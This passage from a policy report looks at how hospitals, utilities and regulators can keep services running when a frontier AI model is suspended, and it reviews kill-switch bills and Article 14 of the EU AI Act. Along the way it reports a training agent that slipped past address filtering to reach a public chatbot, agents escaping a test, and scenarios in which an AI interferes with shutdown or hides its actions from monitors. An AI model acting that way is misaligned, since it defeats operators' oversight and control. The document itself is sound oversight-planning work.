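The case is encouraging for ordinary office work, but it was an easy test because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most customers went back to something they had used the week before. No safety-critical service is known to have switched models that evening. Mythos 5 came closest to a protective role, since its users were defending computer systems, but they had also had it for only three days.

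### A training pause that needed no fallback

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows how much easier it is to stop an AI that nobody outside the company relies on. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the internet address filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). By OpenAI's dates, the pause lasted until 1 October.

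ChatGPT and the public API kept running throughout the pause in training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), so no customer lost a service. The pause still set OpenAI back, because it does not intend to restart the run in which the agent escaped. A stopped training run is in a passive safe state with respect to escaping agents, since files on a disk do nothing by themselves, though protecting those files from theft takes continuous work. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. It can do so without checking whether a hospital or a waterworks is ready, which is a good reason to keep pauses in training separate from pauses in use.

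### Why an older model may share the defect

Developers tend to reuse training data, methods and safety filters from one model to the next, so a flaw that comes from any of these is likely to be in the older model too. Suppose two models each miss 5 per cent of attacks in a test. If their misses are unrelated, the older model has a 95 per cent chance of catching an attack that got past the newer one. If the older model also misses four-fifths of the attacks that the newer one misses, the chance is 20 per cent. After a pause, it is therefore better to run the older model on the cases that caused the pause than to rely on its overall test score.

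Anthropic did this in June, though for another purpose. It gave other models the tasks from the Amazon report and found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All the models it tested could also write the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic took this as evidence that the behaviour was routine defensive work and that the order was unnecessary. That may be right, but the results also mean that moving everyone to Opus 4.8 would not have removed the danger if the behaviour had been dangerous. Switching to another developer would not have helped either, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 passed the same tests.

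Models from one company also share computers and software. On 16 June, during the suspension, all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models had error rates of around 10 per cent at the same time, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4692* (2026). A second supplier would have protected a customer against this fault, but not against the one in the Amazon report.

There is little evidence on whether a fallback model can handle the extra load. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 12 minutes of problems with the fallback model, starting 73 minutes after the suspension notice. IsDown also lists six incidents with Opus 4.8 in the two weeks before the suspension, so the timing is weak evidence that extra load caused the problems. A developer that withdraws a large model can use the computers that ran it to run the smaller one. If customers all switched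 to a rival company instead, the rival would not have those computers.

Older models eventually become unavailable. On 15 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still suspended, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, both from May 2025. Requests to them then returned errors and were not automatically sent to another model. A plan that names a particular model as its fallback can therefore stop working in about a year, even if nobody at the hospital or factory has changed it.

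### Simple controllers

A simple controller is usually the best fallback for equipment that needs steering within seconds. It contains no learned model, so it can't have the same flaw as the AI's model, but it may read the same sensors. If both use the same faulty thermometer, the controller will get the same wrong readings as the AI.

The handover itself needs care. Many industrial controllers set their output by a rule of the form

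u = K·e + I

where e is the gap between the target and the measurement, K is a fixed gain, and I is a correction that builds up over time. Say that the AI holds a cooling valve 60 per cent open, e is 2 °C and K is 5 per cent per degree. The controller takes over smoothly if I stands at 50. If I has stood at 20 since the last test, the valve drops to 30 per cent open at the moment of the switch, and the plant warms until the correction has built up again.

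Engineers avoid the jump by having the idle controller track the AI's output and adjust I to match. This is sensible for planned maintenance. If the AI is under suspicion, however, the controller will start from the AI's last setting, which may be wrong. It is then safer to start from the last setting the operators trusted, even if that causes a jump.

### People, and what happens to their skill

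People do not share a model's defects, but they are slower, and there may be too few of them, as in the San Francisco blackout. They also lose skills they do not use.

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. A senior executive at Banner Health, a US hospital chain that examines every AI tool before trainees may use it, warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). Trainees are arguably the harder case, because someone who has always worked with AI has no earlier skill to return to.

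These are warnings from managers, and measurements are scarcer. The best-known come from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy. In examinations without the aid, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, and the two groups of patients may have differed, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop. If it explains even half, a hospital's results from before it bought an AI tool overstate how well its staff would do if the tool stopped today.

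### Running the plant down first

Keeping the AI in charge until the plant is passively safe avoids a handover, but it leaves a suspect AI in control for as long as that takes, from minutes for a machine tool to years for spent nuclear fuel.

Whether this is wise depends on how likely the controller is to fail dangerously during the rundown and how likely a handover is to go wrong. Suppose engineers think that a faulty controller will fail dangerously about once in 100 days, and that the plant needs two days to run down. The risk over those two days is about 2 per cent. If an immediate handover to the night shift goes wrong 5 per cent of the time, running down is safer. If the plant needs ten days, the risk rises to nearly 10 per cent, and the handover is safer. This calculation assumes that the AI fails at random. An AI working against its operators could use the two days to do harm, so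 if engineers suspect this, an immediate handover may be better even if it is imperfect.

### Two proposals

A 2024 proposal called "safe fallback" asked regulators to require AI service providers to have a switching plan, much as hospitals must have backup power. In its main example, a company uses GPT-5 to watch for cyberattacks, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of the model are colluding to launch one. OpenAI notifies the affected customers and immediately sends their requests to GPT-4, with prompts rewritten to suit the older model. Human security experts go on call, and OpenAI makes its misuse filters stricter until it has found and fixed the fault. Everyone has tested these steps beforehand.

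The argument for compulsion is that a developer bears the losses from an interruption itself, while a catastrophe would mostly harm others, so it will tend to stop too late and prepare too little. The proposal was explicitly tentative and left open which fallback would be best. The June suspension resembled the proposal in Anthropic's own apps but not on the API, where nobody rerouted requests or rewrote prompts for the customer. The example is weakest on independence, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 have the same developer, and the human experts make it credible.

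A later proposal, written mainly for chemical plants, deals with people. It would have an institution prove by exercise that it could run for 72 hours without its AI, under stress, if it had to do so this week. The plant would define triggers for switching the AI off, such as corrupted inputs or an operator's sense that something is wrong, and console operators could act on them without waiting for an AI team. The plant would also set a target for reaching stable manual control, say 30 minutes, and measure error rates without the AI and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill.

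This is the more useful of the two for a plant manager, because a drill tests speed and practice together. The 72 hours seem arbitrary, though. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, and a crew can work double shifts for three days but not for 19. A drill passed before deployment also goes out of date as staff change and their skills fade, so it has to be repeated.

### How US hospitals plan to switch tools off

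Some American health systems, including Parkview Health in Indiana, now design the off switch for an AI tool before they launch it (Bruce, 2026, *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). UCHealth in Colorado can shut off its administrative AI agents immediately and does not let them order treatment. New agents start in a shadow mode so that staff can compare their output with people's decisions.

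Hospitals have also withdrawn AI tools. *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, from Becker's Hospital Review, mentions a billing tool that a Louisiana health system dropped before it went live and a virtual guide for patients in Florida. Nobody's safety depended on either tool, so they were easy to withdraw.

Hospitals are further along in preparing for general computer failures. Parkview Health (2025) introduced an isolated, read-only copy of its patient records for use when the main system is down. The copy runs in a separate cloud environment, and clinicians can open it on a smartphone over the mobile network, according to *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* in Becker's Hospital Review. This makes it largely independent of the main system, but it shows only a patient's past, so it cannot warn of what is about to happen. An executive at Erlanger,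 a health system in Tennessee, says in Becker's Hospital Review (2026) that staff must practise downtime procedures before they need them.

### A worked plan for one hospital tool

The American Hospital Association's *Hospitals Are Harnessing AI to Enhance Patient Safety* (2025) describes software that helps remote nurses watch patient data for signs of deterioration and alert the bedside team. The following plan for such a tool uses invented numbers.

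Nurses measure the pulse, breathing and blood pressure of the hospital's 400 ward patients every eight hours, and the tool monitors sensor data in between. The first signs of trouble appear six hours before serious harm, and treatment takes an hour to start. If a patient begins to deteriorate just as the tool stops, somebody has to notice within five hours, which is the coping time. With rounds every eight hours, nurses would notice too late for three patients in eight. With rounds every four hours, they would notice every case with at least an hour to spare.

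The fallback is therefore for nurses to do a round every four hours using an early warning score. They can calculate the score on paper by adding up points for abnormal readings. The extra rounds mean 1,200 more measurements a day. At six minutes each, these take 120 hours, which requires five additional nurses on duty around the clock.

Those five nurses have to arrive within two hours. The normal rounds cover 50 patients an hour, and the extra nurses double that rate. Two hours at 50 and three at 100 cover all 400 patients, just inside the five-hour limit.

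| Time after the pause | Action |
|---|---|
| At once | Duty manager tells every ward, and all screens show that the tool is off |
| Within 15 minutes | Duty manager calls in five nurses from the hospital's own list |
| Within 2 hours | Extra nurses start work, and rounds move to every four hours |
| Within 5 hours | Nurses have measured and scored every patient |
| Day 3 | Managers decide whether to postpone planned operations |

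The screens matter because a tool that is off looks the same as a tool with nothing to report. Most patients can't help because they don't know the tool exists.

If the hospital paused the tool because it had missed a deteriorating patient, nurses can't rely on its last scores for the other patients. They should start with the patients who have gone longest without a round, and use their own instruments in case the sensors were at fault. The extra nurses should come from the hospital's own list, because a supplier may switch the tool off everywhere at once, and every hospital in the region would be calling the same staffing agencies.

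A pause of 19 days, as in June, would take 2,280 extra nursing hours, which few hospitals could find without cutting something else. Postponing planned operations until the wards hold 300 patients, a partial version of running the plant down, would halve the need from five extra nurses to two and a half.

The hospital can practise on one ward each month by hiding the tool's alerts from the ward staff for a shift. A supervisor still sees the alerts and steps in if the nurses miss a patient. The drill shows how quickly the extra staff arrive and how many patients they find in time. After the supplier repairs the tool, it first runs with its alerts hidden from ward staff again, alongside the four-hourly rounds. A ward returns to eight-hourly rounds only after the tool has flagged the patients that the ward's nurses found by hand.

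## What shutdown laws and bills require for dependent systems

No law required the hospital in the last example to draw up its plan. Legislators have written in some detail about the power to stop an AI, but much less about the services that depend on it. The European Union's AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state" but does not define the term. The main American bill would require officials to consider backups when they write the rules, but would let them order a shutdown even if no backup existed. For now, the operator of a dependent service has most of the responsibility for keeping it going, under laws about water or hospitals rather than AI.

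### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Act doesn't make clear what has to be safe. Article 14 refers to the AI system, whereas IEC 61508 applies the term "safe state" to the equipment under control. On a narrow reading, a supplier complies if its software stops cleanly, whatever the pumps do next. On a wider reading, the pumps must end up safe too. The wider reading fits Article 14 better, because the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But a supplier alone can't ensure that the pumps end up safe, since that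 also depends on the customer's equipment. Article 14 also doesn't specify how long the safe state must last or who must maintain an active one. Article 15, on robustness, mentions backup plans only as something a supplier may use.

Article 14 provides a stop button for the people who supervise the system where it is used, which leaves another gap. If a developer withdraws the underlying model, the waterworks has an outage without anyone pressing the button, and the safe halt that the supplier designed may never run. Suppliers could close this gap by making the equipment respond to a lost connection exactly as it responds to the button.

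The Act may not cover the systems that people depend on most. One of its recitals describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function, and gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. An AI that runs the pumps is arguably outside that description. The Act's formal definition is wider and includes components whose failure endangers health, so a court could rule either way.

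Under the EU AI Act as adopted, Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as water supply, and a year later to AI inside regulated products. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. On that timetable, Article 14 does not apply to anyone yet.

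### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, introduced 23 July 2026), addresses dependence more directly. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A Reed Smith lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* thinks the revenue threshold should ease fears that the bill will reach everyday deployers. The threshold also means that the bill would not require an ordinary waterworks to keep a fallback.

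The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. While writing them, the Secretary "shall consider" requiring a graduated set of measures, including moving "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

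A duty to consider has some force in American law, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a factor that Congress told it to weigh. But the Secretary could consider backups and still leave them out after giving reasons. Even a rule that required backups would bind only the developer, who can redirect requests to an older model but cannot install a standby controller in somebody else's pumping station.

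The emergency section does not require a working backup either. Once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the government may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". An order could be proportionate to the incident and still leave a hospital without a tool it needs. The section does not require officials to consider the hospital, though a careful official would.

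The company must, "to the extent practicable", tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them. The bill sets no minimum time between this notice and the shutdown. The company may also have little to tell them, since it sees requests from an account and may not know that a pump depends on the answers.

A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, but the order stays in effect in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition is denied if the Secretary does not respond by then. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill gives the company's customers no equivalent to the petition or the court review. It also sets no expiry date for an order, so a customer could not know whether to plan for days or months.

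The penalties give developers a reason to shut down quickly. Breaking the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A developer that delayed a shutdown for a few hours so that hospitals could switch would risk the higher fine, though the Secretary would have to take good faith into account. It would risk no penalty under the bill if it stopped at once and sent its notices, even if the shutdown harmed the hospitals.

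### Who decides, and when

Frazier and Klaassen, in the legal publication Lawfare, consider it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown and when that would be justified. Alan Rozenshtein, also in Lawfare, made a similar complaint about the export-control order that suspended Fable 5 in June. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises his argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

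Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. CISA works to protect infrastructure, so some relevant knowledge would be available. The bill does not require anyone to consult the agencies that oversee drinking water or hospitals.

Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI concealing its actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario" in which an AI pursues a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage also counts. An emergency order can be issued only after an incident has occurred, though a credible risk of one is enough for the graduated measures that the rules might contain. Dependent services could use the period of credible risk to prepare their fallbacks, but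 an order that comes after the incident will more often have to take effect at once.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the June suspension and the intrusion into Hugging Face. The bill's definitions don't clearly cover either case. In June, researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, and a model that does what a user asks is not obviously pursuing its own goal. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, and the definition excludes structured testing, though one could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. If the emergency power did not apply, officials might use export law again, which gives customers no right to notice.

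### Other American proposals and the British one

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the decision to the companies. The bill, probably S. 5417, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent on 16 September and that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

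Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. As Kennedy described it, the company selling the model would have to do that. Paul's example is still useful because if a pharmacy's checking program runs on that model, somebody has to check the prescriptions while the model is off. Paul also proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause delay.

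Representative Thomas Kean has introduced another kill-switch bill in the House. All of these bills are unlikely to pass. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Senate's AI bills. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. H.R. 9917 was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

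On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. An executive order directs state agencies and generally cannot impose new duties on private companies by itself, so a developer's obligations would need another legal basis.

Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. H.R. 9917 has a similar clause, but it applies to officials. Gamecytus' *outcry from big ai firms over california ai kill switch bill* (2024), a reposted news report, describes AI companies' protests against SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it did not account for whether a system was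 used in a high-risk setting. That criticism has merit here, because a model's size is a poor guide to how many pumps or hospital wards depend on it.

In Britain, supporters of a kill switch proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported on 14 September that the government had rejected calls for such a switch. British services can still lose access to an AI through a foreign order. In June, an American order ended access to Fable 5 for users everywhere. H.R. 9917 would give British services little protection. Its notice duty covers every user, but "critical infrastructure" in American law means systems vital to the United States. A British utility that relies on an American model therefore needs its own fallback, whatever Parliament decides.

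### Choosing what to switch off

The harm to dependent systems also depends on how much the order switches off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. It notes that a switch can act on hardware, networks or software, and that the owner of each may not be the AI's developer. Officials therefore have to know who controls the switch and how to reach them. Blocking one network address or account can stop a malicious customer, but an escaped agent may call for several broader measures at once.

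Some narrow switches are already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. At the other extreme, Colgan and colleagues place cutting the electricity last among six escalating responses, as the least precise and most costly. They also find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

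CSET's rule is sensible, but officials can apply it only if they know what depends on the AI. Even blocking one account, seemingly the mildest option, could affect 200 hospitals if the account belongs to a software company that serves them. H.R. 9917 would not require developers or their customers to keep a list of such dependencies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is a set of actions to "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" an AI, and that companies without the right policies in place beforehand "have no prayer" of making it work. Their customers also need the right policies in place before a shutdown.

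### An imagined order and a waterworks

Suppose a town uses 500 cubic metres of water an hour. Its water tower holds 3,000 cubic metres above the level needed to keep safe pressure in the pipes. An AI agent decides when to run the pumps that refill the tower, and the pumps stop if the agent stops sending commands. A small software company built the agent on a large developer's model. At 18:00 the Secretary orders the developer to shut the model down everywhere, because the model had interfered with a shutdown at another customer.

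The water tower can maintain pressure for six hours, so the coping time ends at midnight. After that, the pressure falls, taps on high ground run dry, and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaking pipes.

The developer notifies the software company at 19:00, which identifies the affected customers and reaches the utility at 21:30. An operator takes an hour to drive to the pumping station and two more to get the pumps running by hand, so water starts flowing at 00:30, half an hour late. The developer may have complied fully with H.R. 9917, since it gave notice as far as was practicable. If the developer had been able to warn the utility directly at 18:15, the pumps would have been running by 21:15.

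The right to petition does not help, because the developer could take two days to file, the Secretary could take five more to answer, and the utility could not file at all. A rule requiring a transfer to an earlier version might help, if the transfer were automatic and the older model did not share the defect. Kennedy's bill would leave the decision with a developer that may not know the town exists. Under Article 14, the outcome depends on whether the supplier designed the pumps to reach a safe state when the model becomes unavailable, as well as when somebody presses the stop button.

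The cheapest remedy is a float switch that starts the pumps when the tower is half empty, whatever the AI is doing. Only the utility can decide this, because only it knows how big its tower is. Existing laws already require many water utilities to plan for disruptions. Since 2018, American law has required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to automated systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires most larger drinking-water suppliers to plan for business continuity.

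Neither law specifies how long a utility must be able to manage without a supplier's AI. The American rules on nuclear blackouts are a precedent, since they require each plant to show it can cope for a stated time. A similar rule for water would put the duty on the utilities, which can carry it out. Small utilities would need help paying to comply.

Contracts can fill some of the gap sooner. TechTarget reports that some companies already include provisions like a kill switch in their agreements with AI vendors. A utility could also require a direct warning and continued access to an older model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends a redundant system that can switch to another model immediately. That is good advice for an office, but for the tower, the float switch is simpler and does not depend on any developer.

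### How long an order should wait

A shutdown order may come too late if it is delayed until every dependent service has a backup. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, published by ControlAI, which campaigns for shutdown powers, argues that it could take hours or days just to reach the right people and persuade them to stop a dangerous system. But cutting off dependent services without a backup also causes harm, so the best delay depends on how fast that harm grows compared with the harm from leaving the system running.

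Suppose an AI does 5 units of harm for every hour it keeps running, and 1,000 services depend on it. Stopping it without warning would do those services 100 units of harm in total. Once warned, they take four hours on average to get their fallbacks working, with the times exponentially distributed, as repair times were in the earlier model. Stopping the AI t hours after the warning then does the services 100·e^(−t/4) units of harm.

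| When the AI stops | Harm from the AI | Harm to dependents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After 6 hours | 30 | 22 | 52 |
| After 30 hours | 150 | almost 0 | 150 |

The slowest of the 1,000 services takes 30 hours on average. Waiting for all of them does more harm than giving no warning, while a delay of about six hours roughly halves the total harm. If the AI did more than 25 units of harm an hour, even a short delay would do more harm than it prevented. These numbers are invented, and in a real emergency officials would have to guess the hourly harm, perhaps badly.

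Preparation helps more than fine-tuning the delay. If the services needed only half an hour on average, the best delay would be a little under two hours and the total harm would be about 12 units. An official who knew this would also have less reason to hesitate.

An order could also treat some dependent services differently from others. If 20 of the 1,000 services account for most of the harm from a shutdown, the developer could cut off the other 980 at once and give those 20 a few more hours under close watch. Somebody would have to identify the 20 in advance and keep the list up to date. The exception would also have to end early if the AI was doing its damage through those same accounts. Colgan and colleagues describe such a scenario, in which an agent has broken into utilities and hospital systems. Leaving it connected could then be more dangerous than cutting it off, even if the utilities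 and hospitals did not have their fallbacks ready.
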